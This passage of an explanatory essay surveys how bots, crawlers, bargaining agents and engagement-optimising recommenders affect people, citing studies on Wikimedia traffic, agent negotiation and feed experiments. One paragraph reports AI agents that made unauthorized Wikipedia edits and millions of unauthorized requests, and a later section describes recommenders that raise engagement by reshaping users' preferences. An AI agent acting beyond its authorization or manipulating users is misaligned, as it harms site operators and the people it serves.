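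In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. It alleged that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year, including 273 for a single Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per buyer. The company says it does not use bots, but a broker with enough accounts and staff can take the tickets without them, and the effect on fans is the same. A month later, the FTC and several states sued Ticketmaster and its owner Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. A seller that collects fees on both the original sale and the resale has little reason to stop brokers from doing so.

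Restaurant reservations usually cost nothing, so a reseller can use a bot to collect them at no risk. If nobody buys one, the table may stay empty and the restaurant loses too. Since February 2025, New York State has barred services from listing a restaurant's tables without its written agreement. The law targets resale, so nobody has to prove how the reseller got the table.

### Crawlers on public servers

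Software can crowd people out of a website by sending more requests than they do. The best-documented case is Wikipedia. The charity that runs it, the Wikimedia Foundation, has to pay for servers that anyone may use.

Readers usually request popular pages, which take few resources to serve because a nearby data centre keeps copies. Crawlers, programs that copy whole websites, also request pages that hardly anyone reads. Slides for the IETF, an internet standards body, show that these pages have to come from the main data centres. Bots made up 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic in 2025 but only about 35% of pageviews, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Per pageview, bots caused about three and a half times as much of this traffic as people did (own calculation).

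Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, date the growth in demand to the beginning of 2024. By spring 2025, the bandwidth used to download images, videos and similar files had risen by 50%. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that when former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Wikimedia's servers can normally handle such a peak, but the bots had left less capacity for it.

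By March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, according to its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). Many crawlers now disguise themselves as ordinary browsers and send their requests through people's home internet connections, so a website that blocks them risks blocking people as well. The foundation suspects that these disguises are the main reason so many websites now ask visitors to prove they are human. If so, crawlers take up people's time even on sites with plenty of capacity.

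In October 2026 the foundation added that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of requests without permission. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the Wikidata Query Service, a tool for searching Wikimedia's database of facts. OpenAI said it was helping to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). These agents were out of control, which is a different problem from a crawler that does exactly what its owner wants.

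The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026) reports that automated pageviews are still rising while human readership falls, but gives no figure for the fall. The foundation improved its bot detection in March 2025 and June 2026, each time moving pageviews from the human to the automated count. For privacy reasons, it deletes the detailed logs it would need to correct older figures.

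In the Wikimedia Foundation's research, users cite search summaries and chatbots as reasons for staying away from Wikipedia, so slow servers are probably not the main cause. These tools often answer questions with material from Wikipedia, and readers may be better off because they get answers sooner. But Wikipedia finds its editors and donors among its visitors, so losing them harms it and may eventually harm everyone who relies on it.

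The foundation asks companies that need large amounts of data to pay for a separate service, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have agreed. Like a road toll, the fee makes heavy users pay for costs they impose on others. *Mining the commons* objects that, although the deals look like a reasonable way to recover costs, they come close to enclosure, the fencing off of common land for private gain. The comparison with enclosure is only partly convincing, because anyone can still read and copy the articles for free within the rate limits. The deals also depend on how well the foundation can detect bots, since a crawler that disguises itself as a reader avoids the fee.

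### Agents that bargain for people

When two people haggle through software, the one with the weaker program may get a worse deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the buyer's budget. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, with three weaker models, using the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed.

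| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from the retail price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3 to 5% | 1 to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 11 to 17% | 7 to 14% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last row as a fall in the sellers' earnings, but the figures are prices. Because the seller's costs stay the same, profit falls by a much larger percentage than the price. A seller with costs of $80 who gets $86 instead of $100 loses 70% of her profit (own calculation).

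Weak sellers seem to lose more than weak buyers mostly because two strong agents settle only 6% below the retail price. Even a buyer's agent that pays full price therefore pays only about 6.5% more than a strong one (own calculation), while a weak seller's agent can accept a much lower price.

Several models acting as buyers told the seller their budget when asked, and then accepted offers above the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, more often than any other model in the study. These were failures by the buyer's agent, and better models should make them less often, but a better seller's agent would also be better at exploiting those that remain.

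Speed matters in these markets too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. With a perfect search function, the best shopping agents came close to the best deals available. But all the models chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though with one model it was only 4.5-fold.

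These figures show what a business could gain by answering sooner. They do not measure the customer's loss, because she loses nothing by taking the first offer if later ones are no better. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race for response speed, in which businesses would spend money on fast replies that they might have spent on better food or lower prices. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait for a second offer.

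### A market at Anthropic

Both studies used simulated customers, but *Project Deal* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a trial with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then traded for them with a $100 budget, without asking them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

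The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run determined the real exchanges. In that run and one other, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

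Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, or it could mean that a modest majority did notice. Participants also saw their results from all four runs side by side, while a real customer sees only her own deal, which makes a disadvantage harder to spot.

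The trial's participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic sells the model that did better, but the random assignment is still a strength. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so a user with a weaker model could not easily compensate with better instructions.

Someone who sold her bike for $38 may still be glad to be rid of it, and she is probably better off than if she'd had no agent. But the better agent would have got her another $27, which the buyer kept instead.

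### If everyone had an equally good agent

Giving everyone the same agent removes the part of the transfer in bargaining that comes from unequal software, but people may waste money on upgrades to reach that point. Suppose a stronger agent improves the price by $2.50 for whichever side uses it and costs $1 more per deal. A buyer who upgrades alone gains $1.50, and the seller loses $2.50. Once the seller upgrades too, the price returns to where it started, and each of them is $1 poorer per deal than before (own calculation).

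Spending on stronger agents is not wasted if they find deals that weaker ones miss. In Anthropic's trial, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, but some of these may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The real run, which used only Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199 (own calculation), even though two of them included Haiku. Four runs are too few to settle whether stronger agents increase trade overall, but these runs show no sign of it.

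The same agent may also serve some users better than others. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had more money to spend, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A seller who knows her costs also has an advantage that better software for the buyer doesn't remove.

On the stock exchange, equal speed makes matters worse. A market maker with one equally fast rival loses half the races for its stale offers, and so loses €20 per jump in the earlier example. With five such rivals it loses about €33, and with 99 it loses €39.60 (own calculation). If every saver had the fastest possible trading agent, the spread would have to cover nearly €40. Giving Wikimedia's readers equal crawlers would not help them either, because each new crawler adds to the load on the servers.

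If every fan had an equally fast bot and nobody could use more than one account, each fan would again have a one in four chance of getting a concert ticket. The queue would then be a lottery in which everyone has to pay for a bot. An ordinary lottery would give the same odds without bots, but the organiser would still have to check that every entry came from a different person.

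## Recommender systems that optimise engagement

A program that ranks a feed can harm the same users it picks posts for, unlike a ticket broker's bot, which works for the broker and harms fans who miss out on tickets. This harm can happen because the program does its job well. Its job is usually to increase engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and other behaviour that platforms treat as a sign of what users want.

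Platforms rely on such signs because they have far more posts than anyone can read. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users of Twitter, now called X, write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. Advertising pays for the service, so the company wants to keep people entertained. To choose the next post, a program needs a more precise goal, such as showing what it predicts the reader will click.

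### Watching more than one wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cares only about its users' well-being can serve them badly, because it observes what they do and mistakes it for what they want. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

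In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. A session of short videos works as follows:

1. Each video is worth v on average to her considered side. Watching it costs her W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
2. After each video, there is a probability q that she would still like another. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her.
3. Each video also has a probability p of gripping her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one without thinking. She can leave only after a video that doesn't grip her.
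4. She opens the app only if she expects the session as a whole to be worth her time.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos until she has had enough, and another p/(1 − p) until she manages to stop:

videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish without improving them (own calculation).

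| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The user's viewing time rises by 40% while the value she gets from a session falls by 80%. At a moreishness of 0.85, she would expect opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The platform records steady growth until the day she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

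Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform had instead made its videos interesting for longer, by raising q to 0.923 with no moreishness, a session would last 13 videos and be worth 6.5 to her, rather than the 2 in the table (own calculation). Session length alone is therefore not enough to tell which of the two changes the platform has made.

A more gripping video is often also a better one. Suppose the value of each video rises with its moreishness, as v = 1.5 + 0.4p. A session's net value then rises from 5 to 6 as sessions lengthen from 10 videos to 11, but falls after that and reaches zero at about 19 videos (own calculation). A platform that keeps increasing viewing time would help the viewer at first and hurt her later, and its viewing figures would not show the turning point.

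The model assumes that the user's considered preferences are her real ones. It also assumes that she knows what a session will be worth on average, so she never does worse by using the app than by leaving it closed. The moreish feed harms her only in comparison with the feed she had before.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for a similar gap between Twitter users' behaviour and their considered preferences. During the study, in February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement. A description from that April lists ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

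For each of 806 American users, Milli and colleagues collected the ten tweets that Twitter's program would have put at the top and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets only partly separates the program's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow, because people also follow accounts that the program has shown them.

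Twitter's selection was 0.47 standard deviations angrier, 0.24 more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading Twitter's selection, but also happier, and they thought worse of their political opponents.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated Twitter's selection slightly higher overall than a plain list of new tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

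One possible reason for the failure is that people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that the algorithm amplifies posts that conflict with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats argue with such posts, and that the algorithm learns from their replies to show them more of these posts. The paper leaves a causal test to future work.

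Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by her own answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those Twitter selected, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side. The new selection contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on her opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they reduced the hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

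The re-ranking could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's program had chosen half of them to increase engagement. A platform could choose from many more, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants also never used the re-ranked timeline, so the exercise can't show whether they would have been happier with it.

### Apps that users would pay to remove

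Someone may also use a platform mainly because everybody else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student said how much money she would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and how much she would need, or be willing to pay, if all participating students at her university switched it off too. The researchers later drew a price at random, and a student could get an offer at that price only if her answers implied that she would accept it.

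The table gives average amounts from the team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user switches off alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| A user switches off while others are asked to do the same | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants switch off, valued by users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants switch off, valued by users and non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

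The average TikTok user would pay $24 for a month in which nobody around her has the app, but would have to be paid $55 to give it up alone. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse for her than being on a campus without it (own calculation). She is in a similar position to the drivers in the valley, who all take the new link even though closing it would help them.

Instagram and TikTok both benefit their users by the usual measure, which holds everyone else's use fixed, and about 90% of users put a positive value on their own access. Bursztyn and colleagues find that the total benefit turns negative once they include the harm to people who don't use the apps. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

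Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app when the whole campus was to switch it off. The average was still negative because their values were further from zero than those of other users. The share of users who object to an app also depends on the question. For TikTok, 60% put a negative value on the app in the paid choice, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The paid choice involved only a month's break, a smaller step than a world without the app, which might explain the TikTok figures but not the Instagram ones.

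The study also doesn't show that ranking causes the trap. A chronological Instagram could make people afraid of missing out too. But the trap makes moreish content more harmful. In the earlier example, the time it takes to watch one video was worth 1 to the user if she spent it away from the app. If that time is worth only 0.7 because her friends are all online without her, she will put up with sessions of about 21 videos instead of 15 before she quits. Such a session is worth 15 to her, but the same time would have been worth 21 if nobody had the app (own calculation), so the platform leaves her worse off even though opening it is still her best choice.

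### Four experiments on feeds

Ratings of single tweets provide little evidence of how a feed affects people over weeks or months. Four large field experiments measured these longer-term effects by changing people's feeds.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reports that these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook.

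Platforms rarely agree to such experiments, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that did not need X's agreement, because a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension either moved these posts far down a volunteer's feed or added more of them.

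Two more experiments appeared in 2026. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed in summer 2023. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people around the 2024 US election.

All four teams asked how people felt about the opposing party. The degrees in the table are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

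| Experiment | Change to the feed | Feelings about parties | Use of the platform | Mood or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, up to 3 months | Newest posts first | No detectable effect | Much less time | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 1 week | Fewer hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | No significant change | Less anger and sadness while reading, no effect afterwards |
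| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 7 weeks | From chronological to ranked | No effect | More engagement | No effect |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | No effect |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts. The effects are also small enough for a study to miss. The true effect of Piccardi and colleagues' intervention could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the shift that Stray and colleagues found would undo two and a half years of growth in American partisans' dislike of each other, which has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year.

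Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the null results of 2020. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. Users who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed did not move back. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore show no effect even if ranking once changed people's views. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may differ in how easily a feed influences them.

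All four experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone who posts kept writing posts to suit the old ranking. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might write differently. Stray and colleagues expect this would make the effects larger.

The evidence of harm to readers' own welfare is weaker than the public debate suggests. Neither of the two experiments that measured well-being over weeks or months found an effect. Piccardi and colleagues found that people shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while reading, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Partisan hostility arguably harms other people more than the person who feels it.

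### Systems that could gain by changing their users

In the cases so far, the user's preferences stayed fixed and the program estimated them wrongly. A program can also raise engagement by changing what people like.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 40% of the gardening videos she sees. She clicks on only 30% of scandal videos at first, but each one she sees raises that share by one percentage point, up to 60%. A program that always picks the video she is most likely to click on now will show her only gardening videos and get 80 clicks from 200 videos. A program that plans for all 200 will show her only scandal videos and get about 115 clicks. It catches up with the first program after 21 videos (own calculation).

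*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a program causes in its own users or data. For example, a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning about its users, as its developers expect, but it can also improve by making those users more predictable. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden as long as the program does not act on it, and a new training method can lead the program to start doing so. In the gardening example, letting the program plan beyond the next video would be enough.

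Whether the change harms the reader depends on which of her preferences count. Under her original tastes, 200 scandal videos are worth 60 clicks and 200 gardening videos are worth 80, but under her new tastes the same scandal videos are worth 120.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies several such standards to simulated users. A recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences it had induced, but −0.08 by the users' original preferences and −1.09 by those they would have developed under random recommendations. When training also penalised shifts in preferences, the recommender scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 by the same three standards. It was expected to do well by the standards its training rewarded, so the more useful result is that it gave up a little under a third of the engagement.

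The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives the clearest evidence outside simulation that ranking changes people's later choices. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, former users of the chronological feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher than for similar users who had never left it. That estimate is based on the few hundred participants who shared their feeds at the end.

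The experiment shows that a ranking program can change its users, but not that X's program selects posts because they change people. Engagement rose, but it would also have risen if people had found the ranked posts more engaging from the first day. To establish the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that a recommender in use trades clicks now for more clicks later from users it has changed. None of the four field experiments tested for this.

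### Are people's choices good evidence?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. By this standard, hours of voluntary use every day are better evidence than anything people say about an app. People lose nothing by misstating what they want, and a user may ask for balanced news because it sounds better than celebrity gossip. Part of what people asked for in the Twitter study was a feed with fewer opponents in it. If a platform overrides its users' choices for their own good, somebody also has to decide what is good for them.

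Kleinberg and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. In their model, viewing time is a good guide to value when content has no moreishness and the platform improves its quality. They object that a user makes several choices, and engagement data mostly record the least considered one. Watching the next video, opening the app and keeping the account can each reveal a different preference, as when someone watches 14 videos one night and deletes the app the next day.

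Defenders of revealed preference will find it harder to dismiss the students who would pay to shut down TikTok on campus, because those students made choices with money at stake. Their everyday behaviour could not have revealed this preference, since users can delete the app only from their own phones. Staying on a platform is also weak evidence that its ranking suits people. The small seller, for example, stayed on a marketplace because her buyers were there.

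If a recommender has changed someone's tastes, her satisfaction is even weaker evidence that it has benefited her, because almost any successful manipulation would also leave her satisfied. But tastes also change for good reasons. A listener who comes to love jazz through recommendations has gained something, even though the change would count as a loss under a rule that considered only her original preferences.

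### Asking users what they want

A platform can include survey answers in what its ranking program maximises, so that a post scores higher if the user is likely to say she wants to see it. In the earlier example, sessions on both platforms were 13 videos long, but a session was worth 2 to the user on one platform and 6.5 on the other. Asking a few users whether the session was worth their time would reveal this difference.

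Users rarely answer surveys or press buttons such as "Do not recommend", so engagement remains the main target, according to Milli and colleagues. They point to methods that count passive behaviour only as far as it predicts what users say they want, and to others that measure whether people come back later. Returning is a more considered choice than watching one more video, though in a collective trap people come back to an app they wish did not exist.

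### Ranking for common ground

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide find valuable. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would like. A fourth showed posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

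All five estimates were in the direction of less hostility between the parties, but only two were statistically significant on their own. The ranking that also demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. Neither promoting constructive posts alone nor choosing posts for approval from both parties had a significant effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people less outrage or more news than for bridging by itself.

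The pooled result barely passes the usual threshold for significance. The team had ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (own calculation). Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The team announced its findings under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Someone who used all three would have spent 15 seconds less a day on them in total (own calculation), which is unlikely to concern advertisers. Stafford speculates that X's normal feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives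 a relief.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. These two rankings may have benefited society while making the platforms slightly worse for readers, much as Google's detours slowed a few drivers to relieve a busy road. The ranking that demoted outrage did not significantly worsen participants' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

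Other recent experiments had similar results. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes one that compared alternative rankings with engagement-based ranking. A summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a field test on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design let the researchers control the ranking. Their alternative gave users a more accurate idea of what others consider normal, without making the platform less enjoyable.

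### Letting users control the feed

X already lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 76% were using the ranked feed, which is the default. Those using the chronological feed were older, better educated and more frequent users on average, so the people who used this option were mostly those who already used the platform deliberately. Switching to the chronological feed didn't undo the ranked feed's effect on whom people followed, and in the 2020 experiment the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one.

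Kleinberg and colleagues warn that independent software has the same problem as the platform if it also learns from clicks. A browser plugin that re-ranks a feed by what its owner usually reads would give her more of whatever she finds hard to resist.

Their model suggests that controls over the pace of viewing could do more, depending on the content. If a pause after every video let the user's considered side decide whether to continue, the session would shrink from 13 moreish videos to 10, and its value to her would rise from 2 to 5 (own calculation). If the videos did not grip her, the pause would only be a nuisance.

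None of these controls would free a student from a collective trap, because switching off alone would still mean giving up access to TikTok that she values at $55. Bursztyn and colleagues consider taxes and broad restrictions on social media, but think their findings best support rules against design features that make people afraid of being left out. Such a rule might ban messages about how much an absent user has missed. Students on a campus could also agree to switch off together for a month. Judging by the students' valuations, those who wanted the break could compensate those who did not, although a majority of Instagram's users might still vote against it.

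## Recommendations that concentrate people's choices

A recommendation can be right for each person but poor once many people receive it, if it is for something in limited supply, such as a restaurant table, a flat or a job. Each person who takes one leaves less for everyone else, whereas a video is as good for its millionth viewer as for its first. Route recommendations have the same problem when they send every driver to the same road.

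When an app sends too many people to one restaurant, some wait or go elsewhere while other restaurants have empty tables. When thirty people apply for the same flat, twenty-nine waste their time. Songs and news stories do not run out, but when an app recommends the same songs to everyone, listeners may miss music they would have liked better, and musicians whom nobody hears lose income.

### Job seekers sent to the same vacancy

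Job sites typically list many vacancies that only one person can fill. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a paper on designing job recommenders, explains that a program that ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker may send many people to the same one, changing everyone's chances of being hired. The paper leaves this effect out of its own model.

Suppose ten people are using a job site that lists ten vacancies. Each person values the best job at 10 and any of the others at 9, and has time for one application. If the site recommends the best job to all of them, one person gets it and nine vacancies stay open, for a total value of 10. If they apply at random, about 6.5 vacancies are filled on average. If the site recommends a different vacancy to each person, everyone gets a job and the total value is 91 (own calculation).

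Drivers assigned to the slow road could save time by switching, but these job seekers have no reason to ignore the site's plan. A seeker who applied for the best job instead of her assigned one would have an even chance of a job worth 10, which is worse than a certain 9. She only needs to know where the others are applying, and the site can take that into account for her. In practice people apply for several jobs, so crowding will often delay them by weeks rather than leave them without a job.

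Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023), in *ReCon*, spread job recommendations across vacancies with optimal transport, a mathematical method for distributing items from many sources to many destinations with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is larger when a person and a vacancy are a poor match. Their program balances an even spread of recommendations against how well each vacancy suits each person. It did well on both measures with data from two real job markets, but these measures don't show whether more people would have found work.

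### Choices that train the recommender

Crowding can also build up over time. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, use that term for a process in which people and learning algorithms continuously influence each other. In a recommender it takes the form of a loop:

1. People's choices produce data.
2. The platform trains its recommender on the data.
3. The recommendations influence what people choose next.
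4. The new choices go into the next round of training.

Librarians, friends and advertisements have always influenced people's choices. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ in degree because they are on every platform, fit their suggestions to each person, record the results and can be retrained quickly with little human oversight.

Imagine two equally good restaurants that had 51 and 49 visitors last week. An app recommends the busier one to everybody. Half of the hundred diners follow it and the rest split evenly, so the restaurants now get 75 and 25. Someone who tested the app on last week's visits would have found it right 51% of the time, and on this week's visits 75% (own calculation). The app seems to have become much better at predicting what people like, although neither the food nor anyone's taste has changed. (Recommendations may also change tastes, as some feeds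 could.)

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles and sorts the effects by level. For individuals, researchers measure, for example, how varied a user's choices are. For items, they measure how often people choose a product and how varied its buyers are. For the whole system, they look for concentration, inequality or polarisation. A further level covers AI models that get worse over time. A recommender can increase variety at one level and reduce it at another.

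Field data provide evidence for some effects on individuals and systems. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment on Twitter in which the personalised timeline amplified political messages, especially those of mainstream right-wing parties. They also describe a study of a music platform where users who received recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more similar. But field data usually record what people chose, not which recommendations they had seen or how often the platform retrained its program. Evidence about the full feedback loop between recommendations and choices therefore comes mostly from simulations, whose results depend on what the researchers assume about people.

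### More variety for each diner, fewer restaurants with customers

Suppose ten diners each eat at their own local restaurant for ten days, so that ten restaurants get ten visits each. An app then sends all the diners to the same five of those restaurants. Each diner now visits five places instead of one, but the other five restaurants have lost all their customers.

*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) found this pattern in simulations based on the recorded visits of 1,083 people in New York. The simulation keeps the type of place each person went to, such as a restaurant, but chooses which one they visit. With a fixed probability, the person follows a recommendation. Otherwise, they return to a familiar place or try a new one. The simulation retrains the recommender every week on the resulting visits.

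The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all places get the same number of visits and close to 1 if a few places get nearly all. When everybody followed the recommendations of one neural network, the coefficient for an average person's own visits fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, but the coefficient for the whole city rose by 47%, to 0.7. Much of the new variety consisted of visits to places that were already popular.

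All seven recommenders made individuals' visits more varied, but only four clearly made visits across the city more concentrated. One of the other three, ItemKNN, which suggests places that share visitors with the places a person already goes to, made the city's visits about 7% less concentrated. Results for Tokyo were similar.

In that simulation a restaurant can serve any number of people. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, limited how many each could serve per week. They simulated three years in four American metropolitan areas, using the real daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each. Because a recommendation to one diner also changes whom the others meet, they measured segregation by income. Their index is 0 for a person who spends equal time at these places with each of four income groups,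 and 1 for a person who meets only one group. The table gives their results for Boston. Accuracy is how well a program predicts the visits people make without it.

| What the program recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Food venues left without visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Places that share visitors with those (ItemKNN) | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
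| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Places where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| Nothing (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

The most accurate program left people the most segregated in all four areas, because it kept sending them back to familiar places. It also left nearly half of Boston's venues unvisited, even though it didn't send people to the same few restaurants. The program that recommended places chosen by similar people mixed incomes better than real life does but left the most venues unvisited, so judging these programs by segregation alone would lead a city to a choice that is bad for its restaurants.

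Weekly retraining caused 55 to 75% of the venue losses. A venue that nobody has visited for four months drops out of the training data, so the program stops recommending it. These losses were most common in quiet neighbourhoods and somewhat more common in poorer ones.

The percentages are not forecasts of closures. A venue counts as unvisited if none of the simulated residents went there, but tens of thousands of other people in the data did not change their behavior. In the main version, every resident also follows the recommendations on every food trip. A real platform could recommend a restaurant for its menu or reviews even if it had no recent visitors. The comparison with programs trained only once is more informative because both versions share these assumptions.

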